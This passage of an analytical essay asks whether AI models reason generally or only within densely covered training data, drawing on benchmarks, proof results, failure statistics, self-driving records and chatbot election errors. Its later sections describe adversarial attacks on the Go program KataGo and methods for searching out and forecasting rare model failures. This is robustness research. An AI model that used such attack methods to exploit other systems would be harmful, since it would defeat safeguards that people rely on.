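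Playing efficiently doesn't rule out such preparation. The score counts only the moves a player makes in the test game and ignores any practice beforehand. Somebody who has spent years on puzzle games will also try the keys in a sensible order and guess early that a coloured bar is a timer. In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given what it already knows and has experienced. ARC-AGI-3 measures the new experience quite well, but for a commercial model nobody outside the company can measure the old. (Nor is Astra efficient with money. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid people less than $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.)

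Even if OpenAI did train on a hundred thousand generated games, Astra still learned nearly all of the private games, which were made by hand to be unlike the public ones. Practice on so many different games may have taught it a general method for finding out rules, just as the transformers of Raventós and colleagues switched to a general method after enough different training tasks. If so, dense and varied training did produce general skill, though perhaps only over a limited range of tasks. The method could work for every game on a 64-by-64 grid and still fail where chance plays a part, where other people react, or where nobody can say for certain who has won.

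### Two models with matching scores

If dense coverage hides differences between models, two models with equal scores on the older, well-covered tests might score very differently on the new one. ARC Prize's *Results*, the foundation's table of scores, includes such a pair. The third model in this comparison also fits the hypothesis, but in a different way.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
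|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5 | 83.9 | 72.4 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, score the same on the first test. They are two points apart on the second and seventy points apart on the third. Someone who had seen only the first two results would have had no reason to expect such a large gap on the third.

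The comparison is seriously flawed because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that a score may come from either harness, but its table of results doesn't show which one each model used. Sonnet's 72.4 per cent probably comes from the Provider Adapter, because in the Standard harness that score would put it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, a much larger improvement than its other scores suggest. There is no similar evidence of which harness Inkling used. If it ran in the Standard harness, memory features explain some of the gap. These features roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games. Tripling Inkling's score would bring it to about 8 per cent, so most of the gap would probably remain, but this is a guess because the features helped some models far more than others.

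Even with the same harness, a seventy-point gap doesn't necessarily mean that one model reasons generally and the other doesn't. The scoring exaggerates differences because it squares move counts and gives later levels the most weight, and a player who misreads the rules early on may never reach those levels. If models either understand a game or don't, as the foundation observed, a modest difference in ability could separate a score near zero from a very good one. In the foundation's table, no model that scored below 83 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 scored above about 10 on ARC-AGI-3, and Sonnet and Inkling fall on either side of that threshold.

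This explanation fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well, since it scored well above Sonnet on ARC-AGI-2. Its 7.8 per cent comes from the official harness, and even the estimated 30 per cent with memory features would leave it far behind. This suggests that high scores on the older puzzles had become a poor measure of how well a model learns something new.

### Proofs that nobody had written

Mathematics offers tasks whose answers are not in the training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture by July 2026. According to the conjecture, any network that stays connected when any one link is removed has a set of closed loops that together use every link exactly twice. In the autumn, OpenAI produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid with an outside force acting on it, and Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann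 hypothesis. Mathematicians had tried since 1859 to prove that hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are spread out. Faisal writes that the ARC Prize organisers cite both autumn proofs in their account of the year and think the proofs draw on the same abilities as the games, namely setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring.

These proofs rule out the simplest version of the coverage claim, that the model just looks up stored answers. Because the problems were open, the training data could not have contained a proof of any of them, even in a reworded form. For the same reason, leaked test questions could not have supplied the answers.

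A more careful defender of the coverage explanation can reply, as Leech did about the mathematics of 2025, that the proofs may only recombine known techniques. A model's training data includes almost everything mathematicians have published, including many failed attempts and partial results on these problems. The data therefore covers the area around a famous open problem densely, even though it lacks the answer. On this view, the model interpolated between its training examples as usual, and the only surprise is that the gap was narrow enough for this to work.

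This reply requires filling in to accomplish a lot. If a proof were a chain of ten steps, with a thousand known techniques available for each, which is much too simple a picture, there would be $1000^{10} = 10^{30}$ possible chains. Nearly all of them would be useless, and no example in the literature would show which one works. Like the reader of Levesque's Book C, a model that finds a working chain needs a general way of putting the parts together, whether that is good judgement about the next step or a search that detects progress.

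Chollet's account of novelty supports the same conclusion. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, he says that adapting to a new task takes a stock of reusable functions and the ability to recombine them into a new program. If so, the objection that a model "only recombined known techniques" describes general competence.

The proofs don't show how far the ability extends. According to the foundation's paper, reasoning models can automate any field that they know thoroughly and in which answers can be checked exactly. Mathematics meets both conditions about as well as any field can. With a checker, a model can fail a thousand times and keep the one attempt that works, but that doesn't help a lawyer or doctor who has one chance to be right. People also chose the problems, and in Alpöge's case took part in the work, so the model doesn't deserve credit for every step.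 The problems that make the news are also the solved ones. Without a list of the problems that models tried and failed to solve, nobody can calculate a success rate or check whether the failures were all on problems unlike any solved before.

### What each reading predicts

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. If models now have a general way of learning unfamiliar systems, the models of late 2026 should do fairly well on it before anyone can train on examples. If their success came from coverage, scores should start near the bottom again and climb within months of the first public tasks. The evidence so far is consistent with either explanation. Leading models' scores fell back to under 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, as the coverage explanation predicts, but the time needed to recover has shrunk from more than five years for the first test to about six months for the third.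 General ability would explain the faster recovery, but so would developers getting quicker at producing practice material.

A low opening score on ARC-AGI-4 would also be ambiguous because the test targets what the organisers call the invention gap, meaning tasks that require a new idea and not just a new use of old ones. Models might fail it even though they can learn any game whose rules can be discovered.

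If performance depends mostly on the good memory and sensible method a harness provides, older models in a harness like Schema should come close to newer ones on the private games, as they did on the public ones. If GPT-6 Astra really learns better than its predecessors, it should still do clearly better when they all use the same harness.

In mathematics, people who think models only recombine known ideas expect successes to cluster in fields with a large literature and well-developed tools, and to stop where a new concept is needed. People who think models have general competence expect them to make progress in young or neglected fields too, perhaps more slowly, and to introduce useful definitions of their own. Someone who thinks models' competence is strictly local would have expected a long run of plausible but wrong proofs, and has to explain why the proof of the Riemann hypothesis wasn't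 one of them.

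## How visible failures are in ordinary use

The fourth dispute is whether people who use models for everyday tasks would ever find out about failures outside the region that training covers. People usually ask a model to do things like rewrite an email or explain a tax form, and rarely to prove a conjecture or play a game without instructions. They judge the model by its reply.

People could miss a failure because it is rare. An examiner would immediately recognise a wrong answer to 47 + 85, but may never ask the model for that sum. People could also miss a common failure if the wrong answers look right. A model could misdate one medieval charter in ten for years without its readers noticing, if they can't date charters themselves.

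Let $N$ be the number of tasks people set, $p$ the share on which the model fails, and $q$ the chance that the user recognises a failure. Users then recognise about $Npq$ failures. Suppose one model fails on 14 per cent of tasks and users recognise 1 per cent of its failures, while another fails on 0.2 per cent and users recognise 70 per cent. Users would recognise 14 failures in every 10,000 tasks with either model, so a developer who counted only complaints would think them equally good, although the first fails seventy times as often. Larger samples will uncover a rare failure, but they don't help if the people looking at the answers can't tell which ones are wrong.

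### Waiting for a rare failure

If a model fails on a share $p$ of tasks, and each task is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ tasks is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \;\approx\; \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n}.$$

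After 10,000 tasks without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. The statistician Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983. The medical paper *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without complications as proof that a technique is safe.

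If a model fails on average once in 100,000 tasks, it has a probability of $0.99999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.90$ of completing a test of 10,000 tasks without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 tasks in a row without a failure.

If a model fails once in every 100,000 tasks, a person who sets it 20 tasks a day will wait about 14 years on average for a first failure. More than a third of such users would see no failure in that time, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then. An office of 500 people working at the same rate would see a failure about every ten days. If people around the world set the model a billion tasks a day, it would fail 10,000 times a day, usually for someone who had never seen it fail and had no reason to expect it.

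The rule puts an upper limit on the failure rate, not on the share of tasks that are unfamiliar (the missing mass), because a model may handle a new kind of task perfectly well. It also applies only to tasks like those in the test, so a thousand answers about Python without a failure don't limit the failure rate on questions about looms.

### When failures cluster

The rule assumes that failures occur independently, like rolls of a die. A model with only local competence would break this assumption because its failures would be concentrated in the regions its training data left out.

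Suppose the failures in the last example all fall on one user in a thousand, say, loom mechanics. The overall rate is still one in 100,000, but the mechanics' rate is one in a hundred. At 20 tasks a day, a mechanic would see a failure about every five days and the other users would never see one, so nobody would have the average wait of 14 years. The mechanics would soon know that the model is unreliable for their work, and other users' good experience would not be evidence that the mechanics were wrong.

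Clustering also makes a test smaller than it looks. Survey statisticians use a correction for samples that come in groups of similar items. If a test has $n$ tasks in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group, the test is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent tasks. Take 10,000 tasks made from 100 templates, with 100 tasks each. If the model always gets either all or none of a template's tasks right, $\rho$ is 1 and the test is worth only 100 tasks. A perfect score then limits the failure rate to about 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. Even if $\rho$ is only 0.1, the test is worth about 900 tasks. Benchmarks built from one type of question, such as the MuSR murder mysteries, are probably affected in this way.

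Failures can also cluster in time. A model may answer a question about a tax allowance correctly for a year, until the government changes the allowance and every copy of the model starts giving the same wrong answer. The year of correct answers would not have predicted this. But once somebody compares cases, a cluster is easier to spot than scattered errors because the same wrong figure appears in many of them.

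### Long projects

Some failures are so common that people can notice them without statistics. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

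The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in about a year, but the leading model still fell short of the professional on nearly three projects in five. A client who paid for the work will usually notice when it doesn't meet the brief, so people can see where the models of late 2026 fail on long projects.

It is harder to say whether these failures come from local competence. Suppose a project takes a hundred steps and one bad step ruins it. A model that gets 99.1 per cent of steps right will finish about 41 per cent of projects, because $0.991^{100} \approx 0.41$. (This is only a rough picture, since real agents can repair some mistakes.) The bad steps might be the unfamiliar ones, as they would be if competence were local, or they might be occasional slips on steps of every kind. The score alone can't distinguish these, for the same reason that an average error rate couldn't in the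 first section. But the calculation does show that failures are more visible in long projects, since somebody who asked for the same steps one at a time would see about 99 good answers in a hundred.

The index also differs from ordinary use because researchers chose its projects, whereas users adapt their requests to what a model can do. A shop owner who gets a bad animated advertisement from a model will probably hire an animator next time. Usage records will then contain fewer requests for animation and fewer failures, even though the model is no better at animation. This counteracts the tendency that the third position relies on, for people to ask for something harder after each success. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger, and it may well vary between people who enjoy experimenting and people who just want the job done.

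### Wrong answers about voting

Short factual questions are quite different. Just before the American midterm elections of November 2026, NPR reported that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong (McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The main evidence came from a test of seven AI services for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, whose founder describes it in a summary of the results (Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's most popular autocomplete suggestions, so they were questions people really ask.

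In October, 13.9 per cent of the answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9 per cent could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix 2026, in *TIME*) describes an earlier test in which nearly a third of answers were incomplete or outdated, but that is a wider definition of a bad answer.

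Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through the developer interface. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, reports that the nonprofit had compared that interface with the website and found the answers similar. The rate for Claude is therefore disputed, but the overall result doesn't depend on Claude alone.

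Bot Mutiny also reports that Claude, when asked about Michigan's 4th congressional district, gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. An answer like this may contain no sign that the date is wrong. The state publishes the deadline, so checking it is easy, but many people ask a chatbot to avoid looking things up. A voter who registers before the real deadline never learns of the error, while one who relies on the wrong date may find out at the polling station, weeks after the conversation, that she registered too late, and blame her own memory.

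An error rate of 14 per cent is more than ten thousand times the rate in the earlier example. It can still go unnoticed, because each person asks such a question perhaps once or twice in an election and has no earlier checked answers from which to judge the error rate. The researchers found the problem by checking many answers against the facts. They didn't study voters, so how many people noticed a wrong answer is unknown.

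Some failures in the test were easier to notice, because a user who gets no answer knows it. When the researchers asked in Spanish about voting, 32 per cent of the replies were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 per cent for the same questions in English. Training a model to refuse less often, without giving it better information, might hide failures that users can now see.

The voting errors are only weak evidence about local competence. Popular questions about registering to vote must be among the best covered in training, but the models often lacked this year's answer for the right place. A person who reasons very well but has last year's leaflet would make the same mistake. The errors show that training data can cover a question well without covering its current answer. They also show that users can miss a failure even when the question is common in the training data.

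### Proving that a car is safe

Driverless cars provide the best records of rare failures in a heavily trained system. Their developers can cover common situations on a city's streets very densely in training, and serious failures leave evidence on the road.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to prove that they were as safe as people. They used the formula behind the rule of three. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would need

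$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.09\times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

That calculation assumes that nobody dies. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20 per cent would take more driving, because researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't establish safety before the cars went on sale. They also pointed out that safer cars need more test miles, because they produce fewer failures to count. Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

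A decade later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, nearly the distance in the first calculation. It estimates that people driving the same distance in the same areas would have had 841 more crashes with injuries, which makes Waymo's rate 82 per cent lower. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rate was 95 per cent lower, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The comparison is persuasive for injuries, but it can't precisely measure an improvement in deaths alone. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, there would have been only about three deaths over that distance with human drivers.

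Waymo is reporting on itself, but a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) supports the main finding. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile, counting only those that a person would typically report to the police. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) gives the study's results by city. Waymo's cars had 76 per cent fewer crashes than people in Phoenix but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, they had slightly more crashes than people. For crashes with injuries, Waymo's own figures show a 90 per cent improvement in San Francisco, among the largest of any city. The two San Francisco results are compatible because the IIHS study counts many minor crashes that Waymo's injury figures leave out. A single average would have hidden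 the differences between cities and between kinds of crash.

### The construction zones

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles acted after two incidents near San Francisco. Three cars drove into a closed construction area on Highway 101, and on Highway 280 a car tried to get past highway patrol officers holding back traffic. The department said that Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions. Waymo replied that the incidents at the construction site involved no collisions or injuries. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company then stopped its freeway rides in other states too, and that this was the second time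 in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway service in California.

Waymo's excellent crash record could not have revealed these failures. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on ordinary streets and leaves freeways out of the human figures. A car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything doesn't count as a crash anyway. The failures became known because other people saw them, and one driver's video of the car and the patrol officers spread widely online.

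Three cars making the same mistake in one closure also illustrate clustering. Among human drivers acting independently, this would have been a strange coincidence, but the cars had the same software and faced the same cones, so it was closer to one failure repeated three times. A weakness in a language model is likewise present in every copy that people use.

Construction zones fit the idea of a gap in coverage fairly well, because they are common but each has its own arrangement of cones, signs and workers, rather like the slides in the laboratory of Patel's biologist. Still, the incidents don't show that the cars failed because these layouts were unlike their training data. An outdated map, a badly written rule about cones or a poor decision in a familiar situation could have produced the same behaviour.

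### How far the comparison with cars goes

Self-driving cars and language models have the same statistical problem, because the failures that remain after dense training are rare, uneven and repeated across copies of the same system. Waymo's experience suggests that even a very large driving record can miss an important weakness if it is used to measure the wrong thing or comes from the wrong roads.

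The comparison fails mainly because a crash is easier to notice than a chatbot's mistake. In the terms used above, $q$ is close to 1 for a crash but may be close to zero for a wrong registration deadline. American law also requires Waymo to report any contact that causes damage or injury, however slight. By contrast, estimates that Waymo cites suggest that about 60 per cent of human drivers' crashes with property damage, and 32 per cent of those with injuries, go unreported to the police. People will presumably report an even smaller share of a chatbot's mistakes, which nobody requires them to report.

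Someone also has to read the reports. The IIHS researchers had to classify written descriptions of each crash to find comparable ones, and their paper, *Rise of the machines*, calls this method "unsustainable" as fleets grow. A developer with a billion conversations a day has the same problem on a much larger scale. It could use a model to read them, but a model trained on similar data may accept the same wrong answers.

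Driving is also a single job with an agreed unit of use, the mile, and human drivers' record for comparison. A regulator can ban self-driving cars from one type of road and still allow them on others. Language models have no agreed unit of use, since one user may ask for a synonym and the next for a week's work in accounting. A company can make its model refuse certain topics, but it can't block tasks unfamiliar to the model without first knowing which ones they are.

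It is much easier to run many trials on a language model than on a car. A car can cover only so many miles in a day, which was Kalra and Paddock's difficulty, but a developer can run 300,000 tasks overnight on many copies of a model. That is enough for the one-in-100,000 limit if the tasks are varied and the answers can be marked. A program can do much of the marking for arithmetic or computer code. For advice on a lease, each answer may need an hour of a lawyer's time, and marking all 300,000 would then take about 150 years of full-time work.

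### What keeps a failure hidden

A failure is practically undetectable if it is rare, nobody can easily check the answer, and nobody collects the reports. As a hypothetical example, suppose people give a model a billion tasks a day and it fails on one in 100,000, or 10,000 tasks a day. If users recognise 1% of those failures and report 1% of the ones they recognise, the developer receives one report a day, mixed in with complaints about slow replies and unwelcome opinions.

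Suppose a model fails on one task in a thousand, which comes to 10,000 failures a day. The developer would get a hundred reports a day if users recognised every failure but reported only one in a hundred, or if they recognised only one in a hundred but always reported it. If the model failed on one task in a hundred instead, the same users would send a thousand reports a day. The developer would soon notice a problem if a hundred reports all concerned one type of loom, but might not if each concerned a different subject. Failures spread thinly across many rare kinds of task are therefore the hardest to find.

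Dense training coverage mostly affects the first of these conditions. Whether anyone can check an answer depends on the work. A programmer runs the code and often sees within seconds that it is broken, though a subtle security hole may go unnoticed for years. No such check exists for the elections and court cases that worried Patel.

Whether anyone pools reports of failures depends on the companies and their customers. Cursor pools its users' reactions by learning from the suggestions they accept, but programmers sometimes accept bad code. When a chatbot gives a voter the wrong deadline, the company has the conversation but usually no record of what happened to the voter afterwards.

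A small importer who asks once a year about an obscure customs rule could meet all three conditions. The question is rare, only a specialist could check the answer, and a mistake would leave a container in port for two weeks with no explanation.

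## Tests that could still expose the gap

If a model misreads the importer's customs rule, complaints will probably never reveal it. Researchers who suspect such a weakness can train a model without certain examples and see what it loses, or search for inputs that make it fail. They can also use near misses to estimate how often rare failures occur, or look for signs of memorisation in the training data and the model's probabilities. Most of these methods need something ordinary users lack, such as the training data or a lot of computing power.

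### Taking examples away

The most direct way to test whether a skill depends on coverage is to remove one class of examples from the training data, train a new model on the rest, and compare it with a model trained on all the data.

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained small models on records of chess games. For one set of models, they left out every game that included a check. They then showed these models the first check in games they had not seen. The models ranked the move actually played first among the legal replies in 65 to 68 per cent of games, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for models trained on all the replies. The models trained without checks had learned nearly as much about which reply is good, although they saw no replies to check in training.

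The models that had seen no checks had learned less about which moves are legal when the king is in check. Marosi and Antal found pairs of boards where one move gets the king out of check only on the first board and another move does so only on the second. A model whose output didn't depend on the board would choose the same move both times and never get a pair right. The models that had seen no checks chose correctly on both boards in 65 per cent of pairs at the smallest size and 78 per cent at the largest, compared with 93 to 97 per cent for the ordinary models.

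In a follow-up, the researchers trained one of these models on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which a player can't block. The share of probability that the model gave to legal moves rose from 57 to 90 per cent on new knight checks, but fell from 39 to 35 per cent where blocking was the only legal reply. This looks more like local competence, because the model had learned to answer knight checks without learning to get out of check in general.

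Marosi and Antal also varied how much of a skill's data a model could learn from. They left the replies to check in the text but ignored the model's predictions of most of them during training. If $f$ is the fraction that still counted, the odds that the model favours a legal reply are roughly

$$\text{odds}(f) \;=\; f\cdot\text{odds}(1) \;+\; (1-f)\cdot\text{odds}(0).$$

Suppose the odds are 19 to 1 with all the replies and 1 to 1 with none. With a tenth of the replies, the odds are $0.1\times 19 + 0.9\times 1 = 2.8$ to 1, so the probability falls from 95 to about 74 per cent. A version of this relation closely fitted the chess models and a much larger model's recall of capital cities, but it fitted most other skills less well. The smooth decline looks more like local competence than a general procedure, because Varma and colleagues saw an abrupt loss in networks with a general procedure.

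However, failure after removal doesn't always mean that a skill was local. The researchers cut documents about the programming language Rust to 3 per cent of their usual share in the training data of a model with 7 billion weights. Of the Rust programs this model wrote, 18 per cent compiled, against 45 per cent for the unfiltered model. A good programmer who had hardly seen Rust would also get its syntax wrong, because syntax is a convention that nobody can work out by reasoning. The chess test is fairer in this respect, since even games without checks show that players never move their king to a square where the opponent could take it.

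Once training included the Rust documents again, the model closed half of the gap in predicting Rust terms with 2.1 per cent of the training text that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same level. The models had evidently already picked up something related to the missing skill, because they did not learn all new material equally fast. In chess, a scrambled version of the rule about check took 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn as the true one. This also means that a developer can fill a gap with little data once someone has found it. After that, a test of that skill no longer shows how the model handles a gap nobody has filled.

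The method requires control over training and a new run for each class of examples, so outsiders can't apply it to a commercial model. Dense data also make it harder to remove everything relevant. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, researchers removed sentences that gave only indirect evidence about a grammatical pattern and retrained. For all 15 patterns, this did more harm than removing a matched group of random sentences. For the five patterns common enough to compare, it also did more harm than removing 60,000 sentences containing the pattern itself.

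Facts can be even harder to remove. Sindlinger and colleagues took out sentences that use words such as "anymore" in the negative contexts they require, and accuracy on that pattern fell from 86 to 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When they took out sentences linking the two names in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, accuracy on facts fell only from 18.8 to 15.1 per cent. If a model keeps a skill after its examples are removed, the skill may be general, or the model may be drawing on similar examples that the filter missed.

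### Models that know nothing after a certain year

A cut-off date is better at keeping reworded test material out of the training data, because a text from 1930 can't contain a solution to a Python exercise. The main model in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The researchers gave models trained on such text a few Python functions as examples, then up to 100 attempts at each HumanEval exercise.

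All the correct solutions were one-line programs or small changes to an example in the prompt. One prompt contained a function that moves each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that reverses this. It changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions, but a model with only local competence might also find a one-character edit to a nearby example. The old-text models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, though they improved slowly as they grew.

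A harder test would be to ask such a model for discoveries that people made after its cut-off. Levine and colleagues suggest the helicopter that Sikorsky patented in 1935 and the theory of computation that Turing published in 1936. They also quote Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, asking whether a model with knowledge up to 1911 could find general relativity as Einstein did in 1915. Michael Hla has tried a similar test with a model trained on text from before 1900. The model once concluded from experimental results that light "must be composed of disconnected parts", which comes close to quantum theory. But it also explained particles in terms of steam engines and rivers, and Hla judged its near-misses to be "sophisticated plausibility matching rather than genuine physical intuition".

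Today's historical models are probably too weak for such a failure to mean much. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 7 billion weights on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. It correctly answered 43.3 per cent of a set of easy science questions. The 13-billion-weight model from 1930 got 55.8 per cent, and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller modern model, got 77.4 per cent.

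Factors other than generalisation explain part of that difference. When Levine and colleagues compared their model with a modern one of the same design, leaving out questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved the modern model's lead. Poor scans also hold the old-text models back. With the same amount of computing, training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books gave only 30 per cent of the performance of training on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised that to 70 per cent.

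Information from after a model's cut-off can also enter its training data by accident. An earlier version of the 1930 model had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency in 1936, and the larger version has information about the United Nations. Luo and colleagues found modern library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses in their scans. They removed these and, when training the model to answer questions, restricted its answers to words from the historical passage provided, plus a short list of function words. They then checked the result by measuring the probability that models assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Historical models assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cut-off, while a modern model's probabilities varied little with the date of the event.

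Developers can't defeat this test by adding examples unless they break the cut-off date. But a dense record from before that date may already contain most of the steps towards a discovery, so even a success could raise the same argument about recombination that followed the recent mathematical proofs. The test also evaluates a way of training models, and provides only indirect evidence about the model a customer uses, whose training data run almost to the present.

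### How trained opponents beat a Go program

Anyone who can query a finished model many times can search for its failures. The best-documented search targeted KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on the program, which was then the strongest publicly available for the board game Go. KataGo had trained by playing against itself for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor, and it was far better than any human.

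Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. It started with random weights and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When planning ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers therefore had to be able to run the network on any position, but they didn't need access to its weights. Because a random player would lose every game, they started the program against early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it began to win.

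The first opponent exploited the rule that the game ends when both players pass. It left a few stones in territory that KataGo treated as its own. KataGo passed too early, the opponent passed as well, and the stones kept the territory from counting for KataGo under the scoring rules it had trained with. After training with only 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, this opponent won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without looking ahead.

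Because one could dismiss that as a scoring technicality, Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The defended version was about as strong as before, winning 456 of 1,000 games against the original without look-ahead. They then trained a new opponent against it.

The new opponent got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games against the defended version of KataGo playing without look-ahead. It still won 95.7 per cent of games when that version examined 4,096 positions before each move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The opponent also won 72 per cent of games against the original KataGo examining ten million positions per move. Training the opponent took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

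Yet the trained opponents lost to human amateurs. They had beaten KataGo by finding positions it misjudged, not by playing better Go overall. Human experts learned the ring strategy and used it to beat KataGo and several other leading programs without a computer's help. KataGo's training games presumably contained few such rings, since neither side had much reason to build them. Its results against strong players did not reveal the weakness, because strong players don't normally play this way. This is probably the clearest known example of dense training hiding a gap.

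KataGo's developers then expanded its training to cover this weakness. They added positions with rings to its training games, and added new arrangements as people online found them, until a few tenths of a per cent of the games started from such positions. The updated program defended well against the original ring-building opponent. But after Wang and colleagues trained that opponent further, it won 47 per cent of games against a version of KataGo from May 2023.

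*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports on KataGo after it had received more than twice as much of this special training. A new opponent still won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even though that version examined 65,536 positions per move. A human expert could reproduce the attacks. These results show that training on examples from one attack can protect a program against that attack but leave it open to a similar one. They don't show that KataGo was getting worse, because the 47 and 56 per cent come from different opponents and settings.

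Go suits this kind of search because the rules determine who wins, whereas a search for wrong legal advice would need an expert to judge the answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes two more limits. A search can turn up failures too rare for any user to encounter, and it can miss common ones if it tries the wrong kinds of input. Denser coverage also makes failures harder to find. If a search finds none, a different method or a longer search still might.

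### Estimating failures from near misses

By the rule of three, showing that a model fails no more than once in 100,000 tasks takes about 300,000 tasks without a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* proposes a way to learn more from a small sample. Its method uses each query's elicitation probability, which is how likely the query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording only whether it did so once. Trying each query once would almost certainly not reveal the difference between a probability of one in 10,000 and one in a billion.

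An evaluator takes $m$ queries like those users send and estimates the probability of failure on each, either by sampling many answers or from the model's next-token probabilities. The evaluator then ranks the queries by that probability. About $k/m$ of all queries should be at least as risky as the $k$-th riskiest in the sample. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods, provides curves for the upper end of such a ranking. The evaluator fits one to the riskiest queries and extends it to estimate the highest risk expected among $n$ queries, where $n$ is much larger than $m$.

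A made-up example shows the arithmetic. Write each probability as $10^{-x}$, so that a smaller $x$ means a riskier query. In a sample of 1,000, suppose the tenth riskiest query has $x = 6$ and the riskiest has $x = 4$. Going from the riskiest hundredth of queries to the riskiest thousandth has multiplied $x$ by two thirds. If the same factor applies to each further step of ten, the riskiest of $n$ queries has

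$$x(n) \;=\; 4\cdot\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{\log_{10}(n/1000)}.$$

For a million queries this gives $x = 4 \times 8/27 \approx 1.19$, or a probability of about 6.5 per cent. A developer who had tried each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failure, yet could now expect a query among the first million that fails about one time in fifteen. (A real forecast would fit more than two points.)

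This takes few resources, but it depends on the curve continuing in the same way. The researchers say forecasters could do more to test the fit, check whether the sample captures the extreme cases, and state the uncertainty. They also hope past queries represent future ones, an assumption that would fail if the users changed.

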